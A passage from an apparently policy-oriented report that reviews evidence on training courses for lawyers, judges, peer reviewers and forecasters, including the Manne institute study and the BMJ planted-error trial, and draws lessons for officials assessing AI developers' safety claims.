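| Audit and feedback | Median 2.7 points, mean 6.2 | Moderate | A known right answer and enough decisions to measure |
| One-to-one visits | Median 5.6 points (2007) and 4.0 (2025) | Fairly consistent for prescribing, variable elsewhere | An independent specialist who knows the person's work |
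| Printed material | Median 4 points | Moderate | A message simple enough to act on after one reading |
| Online instead of face to face | Little or no difference | Low | Cases and exercises, not just text |
| Longer instead of shorter course | No clear relation | Low | Content that needs the extra time |

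## Continuing legal education and the training of judges

Researchers have measured the effect of short courses on health professionals in more than 200 randomised trials. Lawyers spend millions of hours a year on continuing legal education (CLE), but there is almost no comparable evidence on how it changes their practice. Law is still worth studying closely because judges have to decide how far to believe experts from other fields, usually ones paid by an interested party. Overseers are in much the same position when a developer files a safety claim.

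### Fifteen hours a year

Minnesota and Iowa made continuing legal education compulsory in 1975, and most other American states followed in the 1980s and 1990s. *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education* (Schein, 2020) lists only Massachusetts, Maryland, Michigan, South Dakota and the District of Columbia as having no requirement. The average requirement is about 15 hours a year, and a lawyer who falls short risks a fine or suspension. State bars mostly count attendance and seldom test anyone. When an American Bar Association commission called for compulsory courses in 1986, it suggested that exams might also be appropriate, but it proposed no way to tell whether its recommendations improved legal services.

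Schein estimates that a year's courses cost a lawyer about $1,500 in fees. At a modest billing rate of $250 an hour, the lawyer's time is worth another $3,750, which brings the total to about 4% of an average income of $130,000. An estimate from 2001 put the cost to the whole profession at over $440 million a year.

Some of the lawyers closest to lawmaking don't have to take continuing legal education. Texas exempts those who work full time for the state legislature, and California exempts elected officials, retired judges and law professors. When a lawyer challenged the Californian exemptions, the court upheld them in 1999 because these groups are less likely to represent clients. Such a requirement is lawful if it has a rational connection to its purpose, so a state can defend it in court without evidence that the courses work.

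### What the requirement achieves

Schein looked for such evidence in the complaints clients and others make to state bars. The table shows the average number of complaints per 100 licensed lawyers.

| | 2002 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with compulsory CLE | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| States without it, and the District of Columbia | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Places without the requirement had fewer complaints in all three years, and Schein concludes that compulsory CLE has had no effect on lawyers' discipline. The figures are too crude to support that conclusion. The group without the requirement has only five members, and in 2002 Michigan's rate was 10.2 while the District of Columbia's was 2.6, so the average depends heavily on which places it includes. Schein also counts New Jersey and Connecticut as having the requirement throughout, although they introduced it only in 2010 and 2017.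 New Jersey's rate fell from 13 to 2 between 2002 and 2010, probably because officials changed how they counted, since lawyers are unlikely to have improved that much. The trends are slightly more informative than the levels. Complaints fell by about a third in both groups, which gives no sign that CLE helped, but a modest benefit could easily go undetected in data like these.

Kyle Rozema of Northwestern University made a better attempt in 2025, and TaxProf Blog's *How Do Continuing Education Requirements Affect A Workforce?* reports the main findings. A continuing education requirement cuts the number of licensed lawyers in a state by about 5%, and most of those who leave appear not to practise there full time. People with few options for legal help also seem to end up with fewer lawyers to turn to.

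This loss slightly distorts Schein's comparison. Suppose a state has 100 lawyers and 8 complaints a year. If five lawyers who attract no complaints because they hardly practise give up their licences, the complaint rate rises from 8 to 8.4 per 100 lawyers, even though clients receive the same service. The distortion is far too small to explain the gap in the table.

Rozema found no evidence that the continuing education requirement reduced the number of complaints. The deadlines for completing the hours had modest short-term effects on misconduct, and they pushed higher-risk lawyers out of the profession at a higher rate than others. Rozema therefore concludes that the requirement may slightly improve legal services, but part of any improvement would come from higher-risk lawyers leaving. Similarly, if an agency made a course compulsory for its auditors, their average work could improve because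 weaker auditors left, even if the course taught the others nothing.

Sirota (2022), in *Can Continuing Legal Education Pass the Test?*, calls the compulsory system indefensible as it stands. Sirota argues that nobody has produced evidence in 45 years that it keeps lawyers competent, and that its costs fall most heavily on new lawyers, solo practitioners and those who work in the public interest. The medical profession studied its courses and moved on from what Sirota calls the "attendance-based didactic rut". Sirota wants the legal profession either to do the same or to drop the requirement, and proposes starting with one skill, client communication, and measuring it at each of Kirkpatrick's four levels. Researchers could reward participants with extra credits, as some medical researchers have done.

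The best argument for CLE is that it may do good that is hard to measure. Amy Salyzyn, who reviewed Sirota's article for the online journal Jotwell, points out that complaints reveal only lawyers who fall below the minimum standard, so they would not show whether a course had made a competent lawyer better. She adds that the number of complaints varies for many reasons, and that regulators may legitimately value professionalism, a sense of community and public confidence as well. This is a fair criticism of complaint counts but a weaker defence of the requirement itself, because researchers could test lawyers' knowledge or score anonymised samples of their work, and after 45 years they have hardly begun. Schein objects only to making the courses compulsory.

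### Regulators that stopped counting hours

Some regulators no longer require a set number of training hours. A 2021 international survey, quoted by Jotwell, found lawyers' regulators "increasingly moving away from a generic durational requirement". The best-known example is the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales and used to require 16 hours of training a year. Solicitors could choose a new system from April 2015, and the hours requirement ended for everyone in November 2016. Solicitors now review the quality of their own work, decide what they need to learn, learn it however they choose, and declare once a year that they have done so.

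Solicitors no longer have an incentive to sit through irrelevant lectures to collect hours. But the new system depends on them noticing their own gaps, and doctors, especially the least skilled, are bad at that. We know of no comparison of solicitors' work before and after the change, so it is unclear whether clients gained or lost. The regulator replaced an easily checked but poor measure of competence with a declaration that is more relevant but very hard to check, and a test would have avoided both problems.

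### Two weeks of economics

The strongest evidence that a short course can change experts' decisions comes from the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which was unrelated to continuing legal education requirements. It ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998, and almost half of all US federal judges attended. Its founder, Henry Manne, belonged to the law-and-economics movement, which analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. Early courses lasted three weeks and later ones two, with classes six days a week, sometimes from nine in the morning until ten at night. The teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the subjects included supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics.

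Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, linked the attendance records to about 200,000 cases in the federal appeal courts and about a million criminal sentences in the trial courts. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in a different year. A comparison with judges who never attended would have been misleading, because the two groups already differed, and were changing at different rates, before any course.

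An invented example shows the method. Judge A attends in 1980 and Judge B, on the same court, in 1984. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the share of A's votes that go against government agencies rises from 40% to 58%, while B's rises from 45% to 47%. A's votes changed by 18 points and B's by 2, so the estimated effect of the course is 16 points. The full calculation does this for all attending judges at once:

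outcome = judge's usual level + that court's level in that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + chance

Here γ is the effect of the course. The first term removes lasting differences between judges, such as party, and the second removes anything that affected a whole court in a given year. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so trained judges don't systematically get different cases. The timing of attendance also depended partly on luck. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted people in order of application, so latecomers had to wait for another session.

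The table shows the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The first column covers up to six years before and after the course for the appeal courts, and up to five for the trial courts.

| Outcome | Years close to the course | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | +0.36 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.61) | +0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) |
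| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points (3 to 29) | +17 points (8 to 27) |
| Conservative appeal votes in economic cases | +30 points (5 to 56) | +5 points (−9 to 19) |
| Trial judges imposing a prison sentence | +6 points (1 to 12) | Not estimated |
| Length of sentences | +20% (0 to 43) | Not estimated |

Ash and colleagues used software to score how closely the wording of each opinion resembled a list of economic terms, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Trained judges soon wrote more like economists, especially in the early years, when these ideas were new to the law. This difference disappears in the data for all years, but trained judges continued to vote against the agencies more often, so their decisions changed for longer than their vocabulary did. In much of medicine, by contrast, training participants gain knowledge but their practice hardly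 changes.

The vote result has weaknesses. In three of the four main analyses, votes were already shifting during the three years before judges attended, which may mean that some signed up because their views were changing. This early shift disappears in several alternative analyses while the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot rule this explanation out. The effect also disappears when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. The design cannot measure effects over decades, because the judges used for comparison eventually take the course themselves.

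Even the low end of the interval, 3 points, is close to the median gain from medical courses, and the central estimate is four times as large. The effect may be larger because two weeks is longer than most medical courses, and because a judge who has learned to ask what a rule costs can use the question in case after case. The organisers also posted material to former participants and invited them to further workshops, and some judges later took advanced courses, so the estimate could include the effect of years of occasional reinforcement.

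### Different decisions or better ones

None of this shows that the judges decided more accurately. Ash and colleagues found few signs of higher quality. Later judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often. Trained judges used no more statistical language than before, and perhaps less, although statistics was on the syllabus. The closest thing to evidence of improvement is a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economic training. Better decisions could explain this, but by the late 1990s about half of appeal panels included a graduate of the same course, so losing parties may have expected the appeal court to agree with the trial judge.

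In 1993 Grady Jolly, an appeal judge who had attended and later praised the course, rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination, calling the decision "arbitrary and capricious". Whether he was right depends on contested views about how much discretion an agency should have, so his ruling can't be checked against an agreed answer. If the course leads a judge to vote against agencies in 56 of 100 cases instead of 40, and the agency was at fault in all 16 additional cases, the course has prevented 16 errors. If the agency was at fault in only eight of them, the course has prevented eight errors and caused eight.

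Judges also gave harsher criminal sentences after the training, although criminal law had little place in the curriculum. Economic reasoning could have pushed them in either direction, since harsher penalties may deter crime but prison is expensive for taxpayers and prisoners' families. A general way of thinking thus transferred to a subject that the teachers barely covered, which means that the organisers of a course may not foresee which decisions it will change.

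Participants noticed little of this. Henry Butler, a former director of the programme, used to tell judges at the end that "there really should not be many different results in your cases". In 1982 the organisers proudly quoted an appeal judge who felt better able to decide an issue in half of the cases from the past six months. The judge may have been right, but would have felt the same if the decisions had only become more one-sided.

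*Strengthening Judicial Independence*, by Kayani and Shah, reports a December 2025 trial in which about 180 Pakistani judges took four hours of online training in economic reasoning over two days. A randomly chosen half took a multiple-choice test of judicial rationality before the training, and the other half took it afterwards. The judges tested afterwards did better in at least one of the statistical models, which suggests that the results from the others were less clear. They took the test straight after the training, so the trial did not measure retention or effects on real judgments.

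### Who paid for the course

Large companies and pro-business foundations paid for much of the Manne programme. In 1980 the *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer, and noted that at least one of them almost always had a case before a federal judge. Judges travelled free to a beachside hotel and could bring their families. Manne recalled that he asked eleven corporations for $10,000 each, in an appeal that focused heavily on antitrust law, and that ten paid within weeks.

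The organisers took some care to be fair. They admitted judges in order of application, partly so that nobody could accuse them of picking targets for their donors, and they invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones. But George Priest, a regular teacher on the course, said that Manne did not provide much balance, because the liberals had to teach unfamiliar topics and a liberal economist "teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Judges of both parties praised the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but the course still changed how he judged, and he came away weighing the cost of every social good.

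Ash and colleagues think the teaching was persuasive because of its academic quality, since judges would have seen through crude advocacy. They draw on the economic theory of persuasion, which holds that if a sponsor commits itself to reporting whatever an honest analysis shows, even a listener who knows the sponsor's preference has reason to take the result seriously. The sponsor will then get its way more often than if it had merely argued its case. However, the sponsor still chooses which analyses to teach. Ash and colleagues note that everything in the course was within mainstream economics, but that a course based on more recent research would look quite different.

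Their study cannot separate the donors' influence from that of economics itself. All the sessions had the same organisers and the same kind of funding, so the study has no comparison group of judges who learned economics from somebody with no stake in the outcome. The same syllabus might have had the same effect if a university had paid for it, since finance training brought utility regulators' pricing closer to standard theory.

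Something similar could happen in AI oversight without anybody lying. Suppose a developer offers an agency a free two-day course on evaluating models. Excellent teachers spend most of it explaining, accurately, how laboratory tests can exaggerate danger, for example because a model that does well on a short biology task may still fail at the whole project. If the course leaves out weak elicitation, which makes models look safer than they are, officials will return better informed but more inclined to accept claims they should challenge. A course paid for by campaigners against AI could produce the opposite bias by choosing the opposite topics.

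Disclosing who paid for a course is worthwhile but probably not enough, given Carter's experience. An agency has more protection if it sets the syllabus itself and tests its staff on both sound and weak filings before and after the course, to check that they have not just become more trusting or more suspicious.

Courts have a further protection. Hans and Saks (2018) observe in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that each side in a trial can answer every important claim the other makes, whereas legislators have no such procedure when they hear interpretations of the science from lobbyists and constituents. A developer's briefing to a regulator is closer to lobbying because there is no opposing side, but the regulator can ask an independent specialist to attend and reply.

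### Teaching judges to assess science

The US Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* made federal judges responsible for checking that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges were to consider factors such as whether the theory could be tested, how often the method goes wrong, whether other scientists had reviewed the work and whether the field accepted it. Few judges have scientific training, so the ruling created something like a natural experiment in whether generalists can assess scientific evidence.

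Courts have a poor record of excluding weak expert evidence in criminal cases. Hans and Saks describe arson investigators who for years told juries that certain marks proved a fire had been set deliberately, although nobody had tested whether accidental fires leave the same marks. When researchers did, they found that the marks did not distinguish deliberate fires from accidental ones. Cameron Todd Willingham's conviction for murdering his children rested partly on this evidence. A month after his conviction, a leading fire investigators' organisation published a summary of the tests, but nobody raised the question in his appeals, and Texas executed him in 2004. Experts in voice identification and the chemical matching of bullets stopped offering those methods after scientific bodies, not courts, found that they lacked a sound basis. Hans and Saks suspect that some judges knew enough to exclude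 weak evidence but were unwilling to because it would have led to an unwelcome acquittal, in which case more teaching would not have helped.

Surveys do find gaps in judges' knowledge. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a test on eyewitness evidence in which 160 American judges averaged 55%, and those with long experience knew no more than the rest. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 164 judges from 39 states. Those with more training in forensic science were more likely to regard themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded more evidence. This is only an association, based on the judges' own reports. Judges who were already sceptical may have sought out the training, and excluding more evidence is an improvement only if the additional exclusions were correct. Garrett and colleagues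 say the effect of training is unknown. Judges also wanted more training in the fields they already rated as reliable, such as DNA, although they were presumably at greater risk of error with bite marks and shoeprints, which they rated lowest.

An experiment shows more because the researchers knew which evidence was flawed. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave judges a description of a psychologist's planned testimony in a sexual harassment case. The psychologist had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read a version with no control group, one in which the researcher's expectations could have influenced the results, or one with a confound, meaning that the groups differed in something besides the material they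 saw. The versions also differed in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

Kovera and McAuliff found that about 17% of judges would have admitted the evidence, and that neither flaws in the study nor its publication affected that figure. Training did affect some ratings of the study's quality. Judges with some scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with the confound lower. Courses should aim for this pattern, because it separates good evidence from bad instead of raising or lowering trust in everything. But training made no difference to how judges rated the other two flaws, including a missing control group, which is a well-known flaw. Kovera and McAuliff also did not assign the training, so trained judges may have differed in other ways, such as an earlier interest in science.

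Later experiments confirm that the problem is widespread. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes a 2019 study in which judges were as likely to admit testimony based on an unreliable intelligence test as on a reliable one. Lawyers who read the harassment materials made the opposite mistake. About 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality, and they criticised the sound study as often as the flawed ones. Lawyers are supposed to attack the other side's expert, but an overseer who reads filings this way will challenge everything and learn nothing from the answers.

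*Current state*, a review of how courts deal with DNA evidence, cites research in which prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges struggled to spot flawed forensic reports and gave less scrutiny to reports from well-known institutions. In an experiment that Hans and Saks describe, people found the same expert evidence better and more persuasive if they believed a judge had admitted it. A regulator who approves a weak safety claim may therefore make other people more confident in it.

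Help at the moment of decision can sometimes make up for a lack of general knowledge. According to Kovera, a well-informed cross-examination helped mock jurors see the importance of a missing control group, but not recognise a test that measured the wrong thing or gave unreliable scores. Testimony from an opposing expert usually made jurors doubt both experts without helping them tell which was right. The exception was an expert who used a visual demonstration to take jurors through each flaw in the study and explain why it undermined the conclusion. An independent critic who attends a developer's briefing should probably do the same with the developer's evidence.

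## Training people to find faults in technical claims

A peer reviewer does much the same job as an overseer who reads a safety claim. The reviewer reads a paper by authors who want it published and has to judge from the text whether the evidence supports the conclusion, including noticing what the authors left out. The reviewer did not run the study and seldom sees the raw data. An editor then makes the decision, much as the head of an agency decides after reading a staff memo.

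Reviewers and overseers differ more in background than in the work they do. Reviewers are researchers who read work in or near their own field, while many overseers trained in law or public administration. These overseers have more to learn, so a course that hardly helps reviewers might still help them. But it might help them even less, because they lack the background that lets reviewers benefit from a day's teaching.

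Peer review is a convenient setting for testing training. In a planted-flaw test, researchers insert errors into a paper, send it to trained and untrained reviewers, and count how many errors each reviewer finds.

### The BMJ trial

The main planted-flaw test of training took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned 609 of the journal's reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. The workshop and the package both covered what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

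The researchers chose three published randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. All the reviewers read the first paper before the training. They received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. Two assessors who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to counted the errors each reviewer had found, and their counts agreed closely.

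Before any training, reviewers for a leading medical journal found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or about 29%.

| Group | Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | Advised rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

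On the second paper, reviewers who attended the workshop found an average of 0.83 more major errors than untrained reviewers (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.19), and those who used the package found 1.00 more (0.65 to 1.37). Trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors, and they spent no longer on their reviews than untrained ones. The package worked at least as well as the workshop and cost the journal less.

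Untrained reviewers found fewer errors in the second paper than reviewers had found in the first, presumably because the second was harder. Comparing only the trained reviewers' scores before and after training would therefore have shown a gain of about half an error, much smaller than the benefit measured against the control group.

### What was left after six months

The gap between trained and untrained reviewers had narrowed by the third paper. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 Cochrane review, combines the workshop and self-taught groups and reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors on average, against 2.7 for untrained ones. The confidence interval for this difference of 0.55 errors runs from 0.20 to 0.90, which excludes zero, yet Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent.

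Both conclusions rest on the same reviews. Schroter and colleagues compared each trained group with the untrained one separately, which leaves fewer people in each comparison. They also adjusted for the number of errors each reviewer had found in the first paper and for the number of comparisons. After that, neither difference was statistically significant. A small benefit probably remained, with trained reviewers finding about 6 more of every 100 planted errors, but the evidence for it is weak.

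The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved by more, from 2.13 errors found in the second paper to 2.71 in the third. Both trained groups also found slightly more errors in the third paper, so the narrowing does not look much like forgetting. The untrained reviewers may have learned from reviewing two bad papers, in which case practice alone gave them part of what the training gave the others. Or the third paper may have been easier, and the trained reviewers may have forgotten just enough to cancel out most of their gain from that. The trial can't separate these explanations.

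Dropouts also make the results harder to interpret. Of the 609 reviewers, 418 remained for the final analysis. Those who stopped after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67) and had recommended rejection less often. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people in the self-taught group never opened their package and so did not reply when the second paper came. If so, the self-taught reviewers who remained were keener than the original randomised group, and their results slightly overstate the package's effect.

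One difference did last, in how often reviewers advised rejection. The self-taught group advised rejecting the second paper more often than the untrained group (92% against 76%), and the third paper too (91% against 74%). Schroter and colleagues regard rejection as the right verdict on all three papers, so the package appears to have improved decisions for months. But reviewers who had merely become harsher would also have rejected more papers, and the trial included no sound paper that could reveal this. Harshness is a slightly better explanation, because the gap in verdicts stayed the same while the gap in errors found shrank.

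The count of errors probably understates what the reviewers noticed. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Richard Smith, the *BMJ*'s editor at the time of the trial, has described another test in which the journal put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One reviewer later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had so many fatal flaws that the review listed only three and offered to supply more. The undercount matters less than it seems for overseers, because one serious flaw is often enough to send a filing back. It should also affect trained and untrained reviewers about equally.

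Besides counting errors, two editors rated each review on a five-point scale that covers qualities such as whether the reviewer discussed the paper's methods and made constructive comments. On the second paper, the package raised the average rating by 0.29 points and the workshop raised it by 0.16. Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor. By the third paper, there was no significant difference. About four in five people in each trained group had thought their reviews would improve.

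### Which errors reviewers saw

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, re-examined the same reviews to see which errors had been found. In all three papers, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups unequal from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

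Noticing that fault may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or careful reviewers may have been more likely both to notice the fault and to reject the paper. Most of those who let a paper through had missed the fault that their colleagues found easiest to see.

Reviewers often missed errors concerning the study's context, which are probably harder to spot because nothing in the methods section looks wrong. Doctors learn early to check a trial's randomisation, and a reviewer can do so by reading one paragraph. But a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the paper to see that a competent study does not fit its context. An overseer would face a similar difficulty if a developer tested a safeguard carefully but in conditions unlike those in which customers will use the product. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument raised this kind of objection when they pointed out that the tests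 provided little evidence of the model's abilities in actual use.

Other tests suggest that people miss most of the faults in a technical document, even plain inconsistencies. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial reporting that 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies, so each reader noticed about two on average.

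### Workshops, written feedback and mentors

The other trials of reviewer training are smaller and less encouraging. Most took place at one American journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors routinely score every review from 1 to 5.

The journal first tried a four-hour workshop. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compares 39 reviewers who attended with non-attendees whose earlier reviews matched theirs in number and quality. Attendees were already better reviewers than most, so comparing them with all non-attendees would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Neither the reviewers' scores nor their rate of agreement with the editor's decisions changed over the following 20 months.

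The journal's editors then sent reviewers short written comments and the scores for their reviews, which also failed to help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) lists three randomised comparisons of this feedback with the journal's usual practice. All three lost many participants, and in the worst case the journal could analyse only 22 of the 150 reviewers it randomised. Feedback that compares doctors' own practice with a guideline does bring small gains, but these reviewers learned only how an editor had rated them.

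Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) tested a more involved form of training in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* They paired half of the journal's new reviewers with volunteers from among its best 5%. For each of the newcomer's first three papers, mentor and newcomer reviewed the same paper and discussed it by telephone or email. The average review quality score was 3.5 for the 24 newcomers who had a mentor and 3.4 for the 22 who did not. The trial may have missed a worthwhile effect, although Houry and colleagues consider it precise enough to rule that out. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.6, which includes the 0.4 points that the *BMJ* team would have counted as worthwhile. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts over three reviews, and nobody checked what the pairs discussed.

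Houry and colleagues suggest that the feedback peer reviewers get comes too late and has too little detail. Reviewers hear from the journal long after thinking about the paper, so they can't try again while the problem is fresh. Teaching people to analyse and write at a high level takes detailed comments and prompt practice, which few journals can provide.

Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, gave junior doctors more regular practice. They sent 78 trainee neurologists at nine American hospitals up to five papers over about a year, each with ten planted errors, and gave half of the trainees a mentor to discuss each review with. The trainees' average score on a test of statistics and research methods fell from 66% to 55%. It fell by 8.5 points among mentored trainees and 13.9 among the others, a difference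 that could easily be due to chance. The second test had different questions, which may have been harder, so the fall does not mean that the trainees knew less. Mentoring did not significantly improve their reviews either. Still, mentored trainees rated the programme higher for improving their understanding of research methods, at 3.7 out of 5 against 2.6 for the rest.

Only 21 of the 78 trainees reviewed all five papers, and most of those who explained why they didn't finish said they were too busy. Officials would probably have the same trouble if the exercise were added to their normal work. An agency that wants its staff to practise on flawed documents has to give them time to do it.

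### What the reviews of these trials conclude

A Cochrane review found ten randomised trials of reviewer training, eight with journal reviewers and two with grant reviewers. It concludes that training may lead to little or no improvement in the quality of reviews.

| What the training was meant to improve | Trials and participants | Result (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
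| Finding planted errors | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | 0.55 more errors out of 9 (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Quality of reviews, final scores | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | 0.13 standard deviations better (−0.07 to 0.33) | Low |
| Quality of reviews, change in scores | 5 trials, 258 reviewers | 0.15 standard deviations worse (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |
| Completeness of the papers, after emailed reminders to use a checklist | 2 trials, 421 papers | 2 percentage points more items reported (−2 to 6) | Moderate |

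The result on planted errors comes only from the *BMJ* trial, so Cochrane's overall verdict depends mostly on editors' ratings. It is unclear how well those ratings measure a review's quality. On the second paper in the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers found about 40% more errors than untrained ones, but editors rated their reviews only about 6 to 11% higher. Editors value a clear and constructive review, which a reviewer can write without finding the worst fault. An agency cares more about finding that fault, so the error count is the better guide for overseers, even though it comes from a single trial.

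A few results look better. In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), 75 professors of public health scored short descriptions of grant proposals. Those who first watched a brief training video gave the correct score more often, agreed with each other more, and spent longer reading the criteria. However, Cochrane, apparently using the same trial, rated the effect on agreement as very uncertain. The video also taught people to use a defined scale, which is easier than finding faults in technical claims. Similar training could help overseers if their agency had an agreed scale for, say, how thoroughly a developer had tested a model, but most agencies don't have one.

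Starting training earlier and making it longer may also help. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that by the time researchers begin to review, it may be too late to teach them how. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) tested a course of about 18 weeks for doctoral students in Berlin. It included 12 hours of lectures, 12 hours of workshops, and homework. In the workshops, small groups guided by an experienced editor reviewed papers then under consideration at the *BMJ*. Each student also reviewed one paper alone before the course and another after it. Two editors scored these reviews without knowing which were written before the course.

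The students' average score rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Of the 78 students, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 did worse. Rohmann and colleagues call the gain editorially significant, although the average rise of 0.36 points is slightly below the 0.4 threshold they take from the *BMJ* trial. The median rose by 0.5. The study had no control group, and doctoral students probably learn about research over 18 weeks without the workshops. The students were also tested straight after the last workshop, so the study doesn't show whether the gain lasted. The journal's regular reviewers still did better, with 30% receiving the top score compared with 6% of the students.

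### Why forecasting went better

The strongest evidence that very short training can improve hard judgements comes from forecasting. For four years the American intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which university teams competed to put accurate probabilities on political and economic events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and tested ways of improving their forecasts, including training some of them in probabilistic reasoning.

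Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that training of less than an hour made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than a control group's in each of the tournament's four years. The course notes *Better forecasting* describe this as a rare exception, since there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions. According to these notes, the project repeated the training each year, so the results show a benefit over a whole tournament year but not that a single session was enough for all four. The *BMJ* team could not demonstrate a benefit that lasted as long as a year.

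The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between what a forecaster said and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, with a value of 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives a president a 70% chance of staying in office and the president stays, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If the president leaves, it is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.5.

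A 10% improvement in this score corresponds to a small change in the forecasts. Someone who puts 55% on the right answer every time scores about 0.40, and would have to put between 57 and 58% on it to lower the score to 0.36. Training therefore gave amateurs a modest advantage that was still there months later, and that the researchers could measure because they had so many forecasts.

In their 2014 account of the project's first two years, Mellers et al. found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well they separate events that will happen from those that won't. Becoming more cautious across the board may improve calibration without improving resolution, so the improvement in both suggests that training did more than make people less sure of themselves.

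Several features of the tournament could explain why the benefit lasted. Forecasters began using what they had learned at once and kept using it on many questions. Each question had a definite answer, which usually arrived within months. The training also taught the same skill that the researchers scored. The *BMJ*'s reviewers, by contrast, received two test papers over most of a year, and the journal had no reason to tell them during the trial which errors they had missed.

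The supply of questions with known answers is probably the most important of these differences, but the tournament did not test this, because the control group could also see how events turned out. The tournament compared training plus practice with practice alone, so it does not show how quickly the training would have faded in people who never had to forecast anything. A legislative aide who takes a one-hour module and then sees no safety claim for a year would likewise get no practice.

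An agency could create some of these conditions. No set date will settle whether a model is safe enough, but narrower questions can be settled that way. Officials could estimate the probability that outside testers will break a given safeguard within six months, or that a developer will change one of its risk thresholds in its next report. They would get feedback on both kinds of error, losing points for predicting a break that never came as well as for failing to predict one that did. These questions are still only a partial substitute, since a safeguard can survive six months because nobody tried very hard to break it.

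### Training a generalist or adding a specialist

Instead of training its generalists, an agency could have a specialist read each filing with them. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested this approach at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly that normally sends each paper to two clinical reviewers. They randomly divided papers into four groups: clinical reviewers alone, clinical reviewers plus a statistical expert, clinical reviewers who were sent a letter suggesting a checklist, and clinical reviewers with both the letter and the expert.

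Two evaluators who did not know which group each paper was in rated it before and after review on 36 items, for a total score of 36 to 180 points. The 115 papers analysed started at an average of 84.5. Papers without a statistical reviewer improved by 4.5 to 4.7 points, while those with one improved by 9.1 to 11.3. Adding a statistical reviewer raised the score by an estimated 5.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Papers improved most in their description of statistical methods, clarity of reporting and study design.

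The checklist added 0.9 points, which could be due to chance (−0.3 to 2.1). This is consistent with the trials of emailed reminders, and it gives agencies reason to doubt that circulating a list of good questions will improve how they read safety claims. But the journal only suggested the checklist and never asked whether anybody had used it, so the result is weak evidence about lists that officials have to complete or have practised with on real filings.

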